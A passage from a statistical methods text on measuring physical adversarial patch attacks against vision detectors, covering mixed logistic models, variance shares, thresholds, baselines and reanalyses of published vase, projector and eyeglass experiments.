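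$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \text{mean} + \text{patch} + \text{operator} + \text{camera} + \text{scene} + \text{lighting} + \text{setup} + \text{run}$$

Here *p* is the probability that the attack succeeds in a frame of a particular run. The model is "mixed" because it can contain both fixed and random factors. A laboratory comparing specific patches might treat the patch as fixed and the other terms as random. The software then estimates an effect for each patch and a variance for each random factor. The laboratory can also add interactions, such as patch by lighting, as random terms.

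The setup term covers errors in building the setup, and the run term covers errors in placing the patch. Without the run term, the model would treat all frames from the same setup and patch as independent, which would bring back the false precision of the 3.1 points.

The laboratory can estimate a separate setup term from the nine-setup experiment only if it builds each setup twice. Recording more frames also won't make up for having only three lighting conditions.

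### Log-odds and percentages

Suppose the model gives these variances on the log-odds scale: lighting 1.00, scene 0.50, camera 0.25, operator 0.05, setup 0.20 and run 0.71. To calculate shares, most software adds a frame-level variance of 3.29, which brings the total to 6.00. Lighting's share is then 17%, and the frame-level share is 55%. *General contextual effects on neglected tropical disease risk in rural Kenya* uses the same method for infections in households within larger districts, and interprets sums of shares as correlations. Here, two frames of the same patch have a correlation of 0.45 if they come from the same run, 0.33 if they come from different runs in the same setup, and 0.17 if they have only the lighting in common.

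The 3.29 comes from the model's assumptions and isn't estimated from the data. The calculation assumes that each frame has a hidden continuous value, and that the attack succeeds when this value passes a threshold. It also assumes that the noise in this value follows a standard logistic distribution, which has a variance of π²/3, or 3.29. This constant sets the unit for all the other variances. If a laboratory bought a steadier camera and halved the standard deviation of the frame noise, the frame-level variance would stay at 3.29 and every other variance would quadruple, even though lighting affected the detector as before.

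*Intracluster correlation coefficients in the Greater Mekong Subregion for sample size calculations* cites advice to use this method only for outcomes with an underlying continuous variable. Assuming such a variable is hard to justify for an infection, but it is more natural for patch tests because a detector compares a continuous score with a threshold.

Variance shares on the log-odds scale are a poor guide to how much the success rate itself will vary. Suppose lighting is the only source of variation and has a standard deviation of 1 on the log-odds scale.

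| | Patch with a typical rate of 50% | Patch with a typical rate of 98% |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate when lighting is one standard deviation worse or better | 27% or 73% | 95% or 99% |
| Standard deviation of the success rate | 21 points | 3.5 points |
| Correlation between frames, log-odds scale | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Correlation between frames, scored as 0 or 1 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Design effect for 200 frames | about 35 | about 9 |

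Martin and colleagues warn against using the log-odds correlation to calculate the design effect, although some statistical programs report only that correlation. Here it would give a design effect of 47 for both patches. In their data on diabetes patients, even replacing a blood-sugar measurement with a record of whether it was above 7.5% changed the correlation within a practice from 0.032 to 0.026.

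Nakagawa, Johnson and Schielzeth (2017), in *The coefficient of determination R2 and intra-class correlation coefficient*, describe an alternative to 3.29. The frame-level variance becomes 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 4 at a success rate of 50% and 51 at 98%. Lighting's share is then 20% for the first patch and 2% for the second. These shares are closer to the correlation between actual successes, but still approximate. Simulation is more accurate. The analyst draws many lightings from the fitted model, converts each to a success rate and calculates how much the rates vary. Anyone reporting shares of variance should name the method used, because the same data can give 23% or 2%.

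The model's typical rate also differs from the average rate. Nakagawa and colleagues explain that converting the average log-odds back into a percentage doesn't give the average percentage. For example, a patch that succeeds in 2% of frames under typical lighting would succeed in 3.1% on average across all lighting conditions, because favorable lighting raises the rate by more than unfavorable lighting lowers it. Someone who wants to know how often an attack will work in daily use needs the average rate.

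### The eyeglass experiment

The eyeglass experiment is an early example of a physical test analysed with a mixed logistic model. Sharif and colleagues filmed the three wearers in a room without outside windows. In the first part, the wearers moved their heads up and down, from side to side and in a circle. In the second part, they kept their heads still while a dimmer changed the light in five steps from about 110 to 850 lux. Each wearer tried both to impersonate someone else and to "dodge", that is, to be recognised as anyone except themselves.

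The researchers then modelled whether each frame fooled the network, based on the angle of the head, the brightness, the printability of the colours, and the type and size of the network. The table gives the factor by which each change multiplies the odds of success. For the OpenFace networks, the two factors have to be multiplied together.

| Change | VGG networks | Extra factor for OpenFace networks |
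|---|---|---|
| One degree up or down | 0.94 | 1.19 |
| One degree left or right | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| One degree of sideways tilt | 1.01 | 0.54 |
| One step brighter | 1.04 | 1.48 |

Turning the head 10 degrees to one side multiplies the odds of a successful attack on a VGG network by 0.94¹⁰, or about 0.54. Sharif and colleagues describe this as a change in likelihood, but the change in the success rate depends on the starting rate. An attack with a 50% success rate would fall to 35%, while one with a 97% success rate would fall only to 95%.

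The effect of brightness was not statistically significant (p = 0.12, and p = 0.14 for the extra factor), and Sharif and colleagues conclude that the networks were equally likely to err at all the light levels. The estimates for the OpenFace networks don't support so strong a conclusion. They imply that the odds of success increase more than fivefold over the four steps from the dimmest to the brightest level, so the data are consistent with a large effect as well as with none.

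The researchers had also designed the patterns to cope with changing light. Without this part of the design, one wearer's average success rate at dodging fell from 88% to 40%. Brightness might therefore cause much more variation for other patches.

Sharif and colleagues published estimates only for the fixed factors. They don't say which factors they treated as random, and they give no variance for wearers or recordings. They report that the model explains 70% of the variance, but Nakagawa and colleagues show that such a figure depends on whether it includes the random factors and how the analyst defines the frame-level variance. The experiment used one camera and one room, so it could not have separated all four sources of variance.

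A laboratory that does estimate a variance for lighting can use the median odds ratio to compare it with fixed effects like these. *Exploring variation in low-value care* uses this measure to compare hospitals. For lighting, it is the median, over randomly chosen pairs of lightings, of the higher odds of success divided by the lower. It equals e^(0.95 × standard deviation), so a standard deviation of 1 gives 2.6. That would be a larger effect than a 10-degree turn of the head, which changes the odds by a factor of 1.9.

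### Thresholds, floors and ceilings

Success rates near 0% or 100% hide variation. In the eyeglass experiment, dodging succeeded in every frame for seven of the twelve combinations of wearer and network. Those seven success rates are identical, but the average probability that the network gave to the right person ranged from less than 0.01 to 0.09. Likewise, the aerial decals of Shrestha and colleagues never hid a vehicle, but the score dropped much more at one camera position than at the others. When every frame fails, the estimated log-odds is minus infinity, and no statistical model can recover the differences from the counts.

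The attack succeeds in a frame when the detector's score for the target is below the threshold, so the threshold determines which patches end up near these limits. Suppose the scores average 0.65 in one run and 0.75 in another, and the standard deviation between frames is 0.05 in both.

| Threshold | Success rate, first run | Success rate, second run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 84% | 16% |
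| 0.9 | 100% | 99.9% |

The same difference of 0.10 in the average score changes the success rate by 68 points at one threshold and by almost nothing at the other two. A variance component for success rates therefore applies only to the threshold used to compute them.

The rule for counting a frame as successful can change the result substantially. In Sharif and colleagues' tests of adversarial glasses, the network classified the wearer as the target in 68% of frames on average. The average fell to 37% when the network's confidence also had to exceed the threshold a careful system would use to accept a match, which ranged from 0.55 to 0.92 depending on the network. One attack fell from 99% to 25% and another only from 98% to 95%, so attacks with nearly equal success rates under the first rule could differ widely under the stricter one.

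Wei, Huang and colleagues counted a success only when the scores from both the ordinary and the infrared camera were below a threshold of 0.7. Their success rate therefore combines the noise of two cameras, and a reader can't tell which camera detected the person when the attack failed.

A laboratory that has saved the confidence scores should usually average them within each run and analyse the averages as continuous results, because this keeps differences that a threshold would hide. Counting successes makes more sense if the deployed system acts on a fixed threshold, for example by braking whenever the score exceeds 0.5. The laboratory can then report the success rate at that threshold and use the scores to find out where the variation comes from.

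Many detectors discard objects with very low confidence scores, so a hidden person has no score. Leaving out these frames would remove the ones where the attack worked best. To include them, the laboratory can lower the detector's cut-off as far as possible and record any remaining missing scores as zero.

Removing poor images causes a similar problem. Chen and colleagues warn that software for rejecting low-quality images may also reject difficult ones, which makes a medical model look more accurate than it is. They recommend reporting how many images were rejected and recalculating the result for the worst case. Suppose a laboratory discards 20 blurred frames out of 200, and the attack succeeds in 135 of the remaining 180, or 75%. The success rate for all 200 frames could be anywhere from 67.5%, if the attack failed in every blurred frame, to 77.5%, if it succeeded in every one.

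### Errors in the baseline

A score drop contains errors from two measurements, one with the patch and one without:

$$\text{variance of drop} = \text{variance without patch} + \text{variance with patch} - 2 \times \text{covariance}$$

The covariance measures how much the two errors move together. Suppose the standard deviation of the score is 3 points without the patch and 4 points with it. If the laboratory makes the two recordings on different days and the errors are unrelated, the drop has a standard deviation of 5 points. If it makes both in the same setup, a dim lamp may lower both scores. A covariance of 8 would reduce the variance of the drop to 9 + 16 − 2 × 8 = 9, and its standard deviation to 3 points.

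Nichols and Jasper's projector experiment shows how a noisy baseline can hide a small effect. The optimised pattern lowered the toy airplane's average score by 0.018 compared with plain white light. Even if the twenty pictures under white light were independent, their average would have a standard error of 0.044, more than twice that drop. A random pattern lowered the score slightly further than the optimised one, to 0.113.

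Baseline errors also affect success rates. The researchers in the road-sign test counted a success only if the network had correctly recognised the unaltered sign from the same distance and angle. This keeps them from crediting the attack with errors the network would have made anyway. But if the network recognises the bare sign in 80% of pictures from some distance, a single baseline picture will fail this check in one repeat out of five. The success rate then varies between repeats even if the attack's effect stays the same. Taking several baseline pictures at each distance would show where this is likely.

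A mixed model can keep the baseline as a separate measurement instead of subtracting it. *Hijacking Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents with Adversarial Environmental Attacks* (2024) does this for software agents that follow directions through buildings. Its model includes each agent's score before and after the attack, with random effects for the attacked object and the individual attack. A patch test could model recordings with and without the patch in the same way, which would account for the noise in both.

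### One number per run, or resampling

Many laboratories can calculate one success rate per run and analyse these rates as ordinary results, without needing a logistic model. Suppose five runs of 200 frames each give success rates of 92%, 61%, 78%, 45% and 84%.

| Method | Average | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 frames treated as independent | 72% | 1.4 points | 69% to 75% |
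| Five run averages | 72% | 8.5 points | 48% to 96% |

We can also estimate the correlation from the five runs, which we couldn't do from a single recording. It is about 0.17, though five runs give only a rough estimate.

This method gives short and long runs equal weight, but that matters less than it seems because, with the variances from these five runs, a single run's success rate would have a standard deviation of 21 percentage points with 20 frames and 19 with 200. The logistic model is more useful when conditions change within a recording, like the head angles in the eyeglass experiment, or when many runs are close to 0% or 100%.

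Bootstrapping is another simple option. The analyst draws five runs at random from the original five, allowing repeats, averages their success rates, and does this thousands of times. The standard deviation of these averages estimates the standard error. The analyst has to draw whole runs, because drawing individual frames would again treat the frames as independent. Language model evaluations have the same problem with repeated answers to one question. *evalci* (2026), a software library for these evaluations, resamples whole groups of related answers, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions along with all their paraphrases.

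With only a few runs, the bootstrap gives intervals that are too narrow. For the five runs above, it gives a standard error of 7.6 points instead of 8.5. If several runs come from the same setup, the analyst should resample setups instead of runs. Even this isn't enough for the nine-setup experiment, because each lighting appears in three setups and the bootstrap would treat those setups as unrelated. Resampling lightings wouldn't work either, because three are too few.

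Permutation tests need the same care. *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates* (2026) tests whether an attack on number-plate readers depends on the camera's position. The researchers photographed the plate with a drone and shuffled the recorded positions among the samples 10,000 times to see how strong a relationship could arise by chance. If several samples came from the same flight in the same light, shuffling their positions individually would make chance relationships look weaker than they are. The researchers could have checked this by keeping each flight's samples together in the shuffle.

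## How much each source contributed in two published experiments

Two experiments tested every combination of several conditions, and both papers give enough detail to estimate how much each condition mattered. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero tried to hide a vase with printed patches, and Biton and colleagues projected patches onto a toy car. Neither team calculated shares of variance, so the shares below come from re-analyzing the detection counts in the first paper and the p-values in the second. Both teams attacked old detectors, YOLOv2 and YOLOv3, so the results illustrate the method and are not evidence about current models.

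### The vase experiment

Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero placed their camera 5 inches in front of the Plexiglas sheet that held the patches, and the vase 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 inches behind it. Each patch was 2 inches square and was either in the centre of the sheet or slightly to the right. They made 80 recordings of 500 frames each, one for every combination of four patches (three adversarial and one plain white), two bulbs (halogen and LED), two positions and five distances. The paper lists the number of vase detections in each recording.

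One recording has 955 detections because YOLOv2 found the vase twice in nearly every frame. Finding it twice is no worse for the attacker than finding it once, so the re-analysis counts that recording as having 500 detections.

| Condition | Share of frames in which the detector found the vase |
|---|---|
| Patch trained on two image collections | 24.1% |
| Patch trained on one collection | 30.7% |
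| Patch trained on one collection, simpler objective | 64.2% |
| White paper | 53.6% |
| Halogen bulb | 23.2% |
| LED bulb | 63.1% |
| Centre | 37.1% |
| Right | 49.2% |
| 1 inch | 67.3% |
| 5 inches | 71.0% |
| 10 inches | 44.0% |
| 15 inches | 31.2% |
| 20 inches | 2.3% |

The overall average is 43.1%, and each bulb's average is 19.9 points away from it. With detection rates written as fractions, the sum of squares for the bulb is 80 × 0.199² = 3.18. The total sum of squares for the 80 rates is 17.30, so the bulb accounts for 18.4% of it. The other rows are calculated the same way.

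| Source | Degrees of freedom | Sum of squares | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 4 | 5.07 | 29.3% |
| Bulb | 1 | 3.18 | 18.4% |
| Patch | 3 | 2.14 | 12.4% |
| Position | 1 | 0.30 | 1.7% |
| Patch by distance | 12 | 1.29 | 7.5% |
| Bulb by distance | 4 | 0.92 | 5.3% |
| Position by distance | 4 | 0.88 | 5.1% |
| Other three pairs | 7 | 0.36 | 2.1% |
| Remainder | 43 | 3.16 | 18.3% |

By this measure, the bulb mattered more than the choice of patch, even though the gap between the two bulbs and the gap between the strongest and weakest patches are both 40 points. The bulb has the larger share because there were only two bulbs, so every recording was at one extreme or the other, while two of the four patches lie between the strongest and the weakest.

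The interaction between patch and bulb contributes only 0.7%. Switching from halogen to LED raised the detection rate for every patch, by between 33 and 52 points. Two laboratories, each using one of these bulbs, would both have found the two stronger patches much more effective than the other two. They would have disagreed about how well the attack works, since the detector found the vase behind the strongest patch in 5% of frames under halogen and 43% under LED.

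Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero had expected the opposite, because the LED is brighter (450 lumens against 390) and they thought more light would help the patches. The two bulbs probably also differ in colour and in how they spread their light, so nobody can tell which difference mattered.

The distance effect owes a lot to the geometry. The patch stays 5 inches from the camera while the vase moves away behind it, so the patch blocks a growing part of the view:

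$$\text{width hidden at the vase} = 2 \times \frac{5 + \text{distance behind the sheet}}{5} \text{ inches}$$

This gives 2.4 inches when the vase is 1 inch behind the sheet and 10 inches when it is 20 inches behind. With white paper, which contains no attack, the detector found the vase in 99% of frames at 1 inch and 6% at 20 inches. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero suggest that the vase may have been out of sight at the longer distances. A patch fixed to the vase would not have this problem, so the 29.3% doesn't apply to tests of that kind.

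The remaining 18.3% comes mostly from interactions among three or four conditions and from accidents of a single recording, such as a patch stuck on slightly crooked. If all 500 frames were independent, the scatter from counting them would produce only about 0.03% of the sum of squares. Separating the interactions from the accidents would require a second placement in each condition, which the experiment didn't include.

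The intraclass correlation between frames is about 0.88 across all 80 recordings. The design-effect formula shows that the 40,000 frames carry as much information as about 91 independent ones, or just over one per recording. Repeated recordings of the same patch in the same conditions would probably give a lower correlation, because much of the 0.88 comes from the deliberate changes of bulb, patch and distance.

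The shares describe only the two bulbs and five distances tested and are not variance components for lighting or distance in general. If the bulbs were a random sample, the 40-point difference would give a standard deviation between bulbs of 28 points. But with one degree of freedom, the approximate 95% interval runs from 13 to 900 points, even before allowing for interactions, so the upper limit is useless.

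### The effectiveness score

Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero's effectiveness score is the average drop in detection rate relative to the bare vase. For a patch *P* and a set of conditions *E*, the formula is

$$S(P, E) = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{e \in E} \frac{f_{\varnothing,e} - f_{P,e}}{n}$$

Here *n* is the number of frames, and *f* is the number of frames with a detection in condition *e*, either without a patch (∅) or with patch *P*. A score of 1 means that the detector always found the bare vase and never the patched one. A negative score means that the patch helped the detector.

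Analyzing the drop from baseline in each of the 80 conditions raises distance's share of the sum of squares from 29.3% to 61.3% and lowers the bulb's to 8.0% and the patch's to 6.9%.

| Distance | Bare vase detected | Patched vase detected | Average drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 inch | 18.2% | 67.3% | −49.1 |
| 5 inches | 90.4% | 71.0% | 19.4 |
| 10 inches | 100.0% | 44.0% | 56.0 |
| 15 inches | 79.8% | 31.2% | 48.6 |
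| 20 inches | 99.9% | 2.3% | 97.6 |

Most of the increase comes from the first row. At 1 inch, the detector usually missed the bare vase but often found it when it was partly covered. Without the 1-inch data, distance's share of the drop falls from 61% to 41%, while its share for the plain detection rates only changes from 29% to 30%.

The bulb still matters, although its share is smaller. The average drop is 52 points under halogen and 17 under LED, a gap of 35 points compared with 40 before. The share fell mostly because the drop now varies so much with distance that the total sum of squares is 30.9 instead of 17.3.

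A single condition can also affect the comparison between patches. In the paper, the best patch scores 0.536 and the second best 0.424, a lead of 0.112. Counting the recording with double detections as 500 raises the second score to 0.469 and cuts the lead to 0.067. The detector never found the bare vase at 1 inch under the LED, so no patch could earn a positive score there. Leaving out that condition gives scores of 0.642 and 0.628, a lead of 0.014. There were no repeat placements to show how much these scores vary, so there is little reason to prefer either patch.

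The score also has a ceiling, because a patch can't hide a vase that the detector already misses. The detector found the bare vase in 77.7% of frames on average, so even a perfect patch would have scored 0.777. In slides about the experiment, Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero say that at 15 inches they can't tell whether fewer detections come from the patch or from poor model performance.

They also report that analyses of variance found no patch score significantly different from zero, with p = 0.323 for the best patch. This is hard to reconcile with the counts. One-way analysis of variance normally tests whether groups differ from each other, not whether a score differs from zero. Averaging the best patch's drops over the two positions leaves ten values, one for each combination of bulb and distance. Their mean is 0.536 with a standard error of 0.133, about four standard errors above zero. This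 is only a rough check because the ten conditions aren't a random sample, but it doesn't support the idea that the patch had no effect.

### The projector experiment

Biton and colleagues made each patch by projecting it onto the toy car, photographing it, and using software to adjust it to lower YOLOv3's confidence. They repeated this cycle until the patch was finished. The car was 33 cm long and the patch was 4.5 cm square.

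They used three projectors, three levels of room light, three distances and three angles, and ran each of the 81 combinations once. The result of a run is the percentage by which the patch reduced the detector's confidence in the car. They report the median for each level and a p-value for each factor.

| Factor | Levels | Median reduction at each level | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m | 0.65%, 15.91%, 76.53% | 2.35 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
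| Projector | 1,800, 3,000 and 6,000 lumens | 6.74%, 9.18%, 29.60% | 0.0908 |
| Angle | −20°, 0° and 20° | 10.51%, 45.49%, 6.34% | 0.112 |
| Room light | 100, 200 and 400 lux | 12.67%, 10.56%, 8.86% | 0.332 |

In a balanced experiment with a known number of runs, a reader can convert these p-values into shares of the variation. Analysis of variance calculates a ratio *F*, which is the factor's mean square divided by the residual mean square. A factor with three levels has two degrees of freedom. If the residual has *v*, then

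$$\frac{2F}{v} = \frac{\text{sum of squares for the factor}}{\text{residual sum of squares}}$$

With two degrees of freedom in the numerator, the p-value has an unusually simple formula:

$$p = \left(1 + \frac{2F}{v}\right)^{-v/2}$$

Combining the two gives the factor's share of its own sum of squares plus the residual:

$$\text{share} = 1 - p^{2/v}$$

For room light, with *v* = 78, the share is 1 − 0.332^(2/78) = 1 − 0.972, or 2.8%.

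The paper doesn't specify which kind of analysis produced the p-values. The team may have analysed each factor separately, which leaves 78 degrees of freedom (81 runs minus three level averages) and a residual that includes the effects of the other three factors. Or they may have put all four factors into one model, which leaves 72. In that case, the formula gives each factor's sum of squares as a share of that sum plus the residual, so the shares need rescaling to the total. With the residual sum of squares set to 1, the sums are 1.549 for distance, 0.069 for the projector, 0.063 for the angle and 0.031 for room light. Together with the residual they add up to 2.712, so distance's share is 1.549 / 2.712 = 57%.

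| Factor | Share if analysed separately | Share if analysed together |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 58% | 57% |
| Projector | 6.0% | 2.5% |
| Angle | 5.5% | 2.3% |
| Room light | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Everything else | 28% | 37% |

Distance dominates whether the factors are analyzed together or separately. The other three shares more than double under separate analyses because the noise then still includes the very large differences between distances, so a p-value of 0.09 requires a larger effect. A model with interactions would give different figures again. The paper also charts the 81 results, and anyone who transcribes them could calculate the main effects and two-way interactions directly.

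The medians can be misleading. The median for 0° is more than four times as high as those for the other two angles, yet angle's share is only a few percent. Each angle has 27 results, nine from each distance. The results at 0.5 metres were mostly near zero and those at 1.5 metres were mostly high, so each angle's median probably reflects the results at 1 metre. That would fit an interaction between angle and distance, with angle having a strong effect at 1 metre and a weak one elsewhere, but the medians alone can't confirm it.

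As with the vase, the baseline makes the effect of distance harder to interpret. Biton and colleagues say that beyond 1.5 metres the detector missed the car with or without a patch. Elsewhere, they say they chose 1.5 metres because the detector was about 100% confident at that distance without a patch. The strongest attack results therefore come from the edge of the detector's working range, where it may fail more easily. Bagley and colleagues saw a different pattern with cardboard cut-outs of people. Moving the camera back made the bare cut-outs harder to detect and also tended to reduce the effect of the trained patches.

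### Sources that neither experiment measured

Each experiment used the same camera, target and background throughout, and neither paper describes a comparison between operators. Lighting is therefore the only one of the four sources that both teams varied directly. Distance, angle and position are parts of the scene, and the projectors are part of the equipment.

Neither grid included a combination that was dismantled and rebuilt. In the projector experiment, the 28% or 37% for "everything else" combines interactions and setup errors. It also includes differences between patches, because the software learned a new patch in every run. Those differences might be small or make up most of the remainder.

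Other figures from the same team suggest it may not be small. Biton and colleagues give different scores in the journal version of the paper than in the preprint for several tests with the same description. The scores below are YOLOv3's confidence through one lens.

| Patch and target | Preprint | Journal version |
|---|---|---|
| Printed, stop sign | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Printed, car | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Printed, potted plant | 0.86 | 0.99 |
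| Printed, cup | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| Projected, stop sign | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Projected, car | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Projected, potted plant | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Projected, cup | 0.15 | 0.00 |

The journal figures are averages of ten runs, while the preprint gives no number of runs for this test. Treating the two columns as repeats gives a standard deviation of about 0.12, or 12 points. It isn't clear what changed between the versions, so the 12 points can't be assigned to any source. The printed patch on the cup looks like a moderately successful attack in one version and a near-complete failure in the other, though projected patches beat printed ones in both. The medians and p-values for the 81 runs are the same in the two versions, so they don't provide a second measurement of the grid.

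More runs per combination would help. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports 20 experiments for each combination of distance and angle. These can separate noise from interactions if the testers put the patch on again and repositioned the camera every time. Even with 20 independent runs, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

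### Why lighting looks large in one experiment and small in the other

The bulb accounts for 18% of the variation in the vase experiment, and room light for 1% to 3% in the projector experiment. Some of that gap could arise because distance accounts for so much of the variation for the toy car, but most of it remains after removing the sum of squares for distance from both totals. The bulb's share then becomes 26%, and room light's becomes 7% if the factors were analysed separately or 3% if they were analysed together.

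Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero changed the lighting by swapping one type of bulb for another of similar brightness. They fixed the camera's exposure and white balance, so any change in colour or brightness appeared in the image. Biton and colleagues instead changed the amount of room light and let the software learn a new patch at each level, so their attack could adapt to the light, unlike Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero's printed patches.

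The scores differ too, because the vase experiment counts frames in which the detector's score passes 0.5. This count can change much more than the average confidence of the detections. In one condition, at 10 inches with the patch in the centre, changing the bulb from halogen to LED increased the detections behind the weakest adversarial patch from 30 frames to 500, while their average confidence rose only from 0.795 to 0.823. That average understates the change in the score because it leaves out frames without a detection.

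A share also depends on the range of every other condition in the test. The vase data contain a clear example.

| Distances included | Detection rate under LED minus rate under halogen | Bulb's share |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 40 points | 18% |
| 10 and 15 inches only | 61 points | 44% |
| 20 inches only | 3 points | 6% |

All three rows come from the same bulbs, patches and camera. At 20 inches, the detector missed the vase under almost every condition, so changing the bulb had little effect. A team that tested only at 10 and 15 inches would have reported lighting as the main source of variation.

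*Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates* reports that a printed pattern around a number plate lowered a small detector's confidence by 20.5% on average and by 31.2% in full sun. For a larger detector, the reductions were 14.2% and 22.0%. The attack was about one and a half times as strong in full sun as on average for both detectors. Sunlight should weaken a projected attack, so a tester can't use one general estimate of lighting's share of the variance for both kinds of attack.

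### The claim that the projected attack is robust to lighting

Biton and colleagues conclude from the p-value of 0.332 and the overlapping results that their method is "robust to varying lighting conditions". A large p-value alone can't establish this. An approximate 95% interval for room light's true share of the variance runs from zero to about 11% for separate analyses, or to about 5% for a joint one. These intervals assume that the noise is roughly normal and equal everywhere, which is doubtful for percentages close to 0 or 100. If the 81 results have a standard deviation of 40 points, a 5% share means a standard deviation of 9 points between light levels, and an 11% share means 13 points. Many testers would not call an attack robust if the room light moved its result that much.

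The three medians also fall as the room gets brighter, as expected for a projected pattern, though they could easily be in that order by chance. The preprint lists the effect of lighting conditions on performance as a limitation. The journal version drops that item but suggests testing the sensitivity to lighting in future work.

The range of light matters even more. In *SLAP*, Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2020) also attacked YOLOv3, projecting patterns onto a real stop sign and measuring the share of video frames in which the detector missed the sign.

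| Room light | Attack success rate against YOLOv3 |
|---|---|
| 120 lux | 100.0% |
| 300 lux | 96.5% |
| 600 lux | 17.8% |

With only the first two levels, lighting would seem almost irrelevant. Adding the third makes the variance between light levels about 470 times as large. Another model, the traffic-sign classifier Lisa-CNN, held out for longer. The attack succeeded in at least 98% of frames up to 440 lux and in 69% at 600. (A second table in the same paper gives 57.5% for that last figure.)

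Lovisotto and colleagues could project about 800 lux of white light onto the sign. The brightest parts of a pattern therefore received 7.7 times as much light as the darkest when the room light was 120 lux, 3.7 times as much at 300 and 2.3 times as much at 600. The contrast between projector and room light limits the attack, and it depends on both light levels. Biton and colleagues describe their projectors by total output, so a reader can't tell how close 400 lux of room light came to washing out their patterns.

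Like Biton and colleagues, Lovisotto and colleagues optimised a new pattern for each light level indoors. For levels of 300 lux and above, they pointed an LED floodlight at the sign, so the type and direction of the light changed along with its strength. Some of the fall at 600 lux could be due to those changes in type and direction.

The claim therefore holds only in a narrow sense. When the attacker can learn a new patch on the spot, room light between 100 and 400 lux had no clear effect on the result for one toy car and mattered much less than distance. The experiment doesn't test whether a finished patch keeps working when the lighting changes, because no patch was learned in one light and measured in another.

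## Using the estimates: error bars, comparisons and the next test plan

The laboratory can use its ten estimated variance components to calculate how precise a test will be before running it. This is called a decision study in generalizability theory. The calculations below at first treat the estimates as exact.

### The error bar on one patch

A patch's average score drop becomes more precise as the test covers more operators, cameras, scenes and lightings. The components of these four sources and of their interactions with the patch add up to 171. If a balanced plan uses *k* levels of each source and *r* runs of the patch in total,

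$$\text{variance of the average} = \frac{171}{k} + \frac{9}{r}$$

One setup with two placements gives a variance of 171 + 4.5 = 175.5, so the standard error is 13.2 points. Unlimited placements in that setup would remove only the 4.5 and lower the standard error to 13.1 points. The nine setups give a variance of 57 + 0.5 = 57.5, so the standard error is 7.6 points.

Suppose the patch averages 36 points. The 95% interval is 10 to 62 if the patch is tested in one setup and 21 to 51 if it is tested in nine. An error bar based only on the scatter between the two placements in one setup would run from 32 to 40, which describes that setup well but is far too narrow for other setups.

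A narrower claim has a smaller error bar. If the claim covers only the three lightings in the test, the lighting terms drop out and the standard error from nine setups falls from 7.6 to 5.3 points.

The variance components are not known exactly, and the estimate for lighting is the least certain. Replacing that estimate, 64, with the ends of its interval, 14 and 2,700, gives standard errors of 6 and 31 points. The laboratory should therefore present the standard error of 7.6 points as approximate.

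### Comparing two patches

The standard error of a difference depends on whether the two patches shared their conditions.

| Comparison | One setup per patch | Nine setups per patch |
|---|---|---|
| Each patch in its own, unrelated setups | 18.7 points | 10.7 points |
| Both patches in the same setups | 10.5 points | 5.9 points |

When the patches share the same test conditions, the main effects of the four sources cancel, which removes 120 of the 171. The remaining 51 comes from the patch-by-condition interactions, which don't cancel.

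Two laboratories that each test one patch in nine setups of their own can compare the patches with a standard error of 10.7 points. One operator who tests both patches in a single setup gets a slightly smaller standard error. The error bar of a shared comparison is also more trustworthy, because it depends on the better-estimated interactions. Moving the patch-by-lighting component between the ends of its interval changes the standard error of 5.9 points only to 5.1 or 8.5.

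The cancellation works only if both averages cover the same conditions in the same proportions. Suppose score drops are 12 points larger under lighting 3 than under the other two lightings, and the laboratory loses its recordings of patch A under lighting 3. Patch B's average would then be 4 points higher than A's even if the patches were equally effective. Comparing the patches only in setups where both were recorded avoids this.

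An ordinary paired *t*-test on the nine differences between A and B would typically give a standard error of 3.1 points, about half the correct figure for new conditions, because it treats the nine setups as independent even though they contain only three lightings, three scenes and so on.

### How reliable the ranking is

With many patches, a coefficient between 0 and 1 is more convenient than a separate error bar for every pair:

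$$\text{coefficient} = \frac{\text{patch component}}{\text{patch component} + \text{error variance}}$$

When ranking patches tested in the same setups, the error variance contains only the interactions and the repeats. For absolute scores, it also contains the main effects of the setups. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, uses the standard names for the corresponding reliability measures, "generalizability coefficient" for rankings and "index of dependability" for absolute scores.

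| Use of the scores | One setup | Nine setups |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking patches | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Absolute scores | 0.36 | 0.63 |

If the effects are normally distributed, testing two randomly chosen patches in one shared setup ranks them correctly 80% of the time, and testing them in the nine setups does so 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When each patch is tested in its own unrelated setup, as when a reader compares scores from two papers, the ranking is correct 71% of the time. The lower coefficient of 0.36 applies to that comparison, even though the reader only wants a ranking.

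Like the error bar, the coefficient depends on what the laboratory wants to claim. If the laboratory cares only about how the patches rank in one setup, the interactions with that setup become part of what it wants to measure, and the coefficient rises from 0.64 to 151 / 155.5 = 0.97. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in tests of language models that carry out tasks through a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools. Across nine benchmarks, the coefficients were 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking the models alone.

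A coefficient should also be reported with an interval. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, collected 60,112 scored results from six language models on four safety benchmarks, with and without scaffolds. The coefficient for a single composite safety score was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. Despite the many results, this estimate was based on only four configurations, four benchmarks and five models, as the sixth model lacked data on one benchmark. Dropping a benchmark raised the estimate to 0.58, and an REML analysis that kept the sixth model gave 0.37. Gringras concludes that the data can't support decisions based on one composite score.

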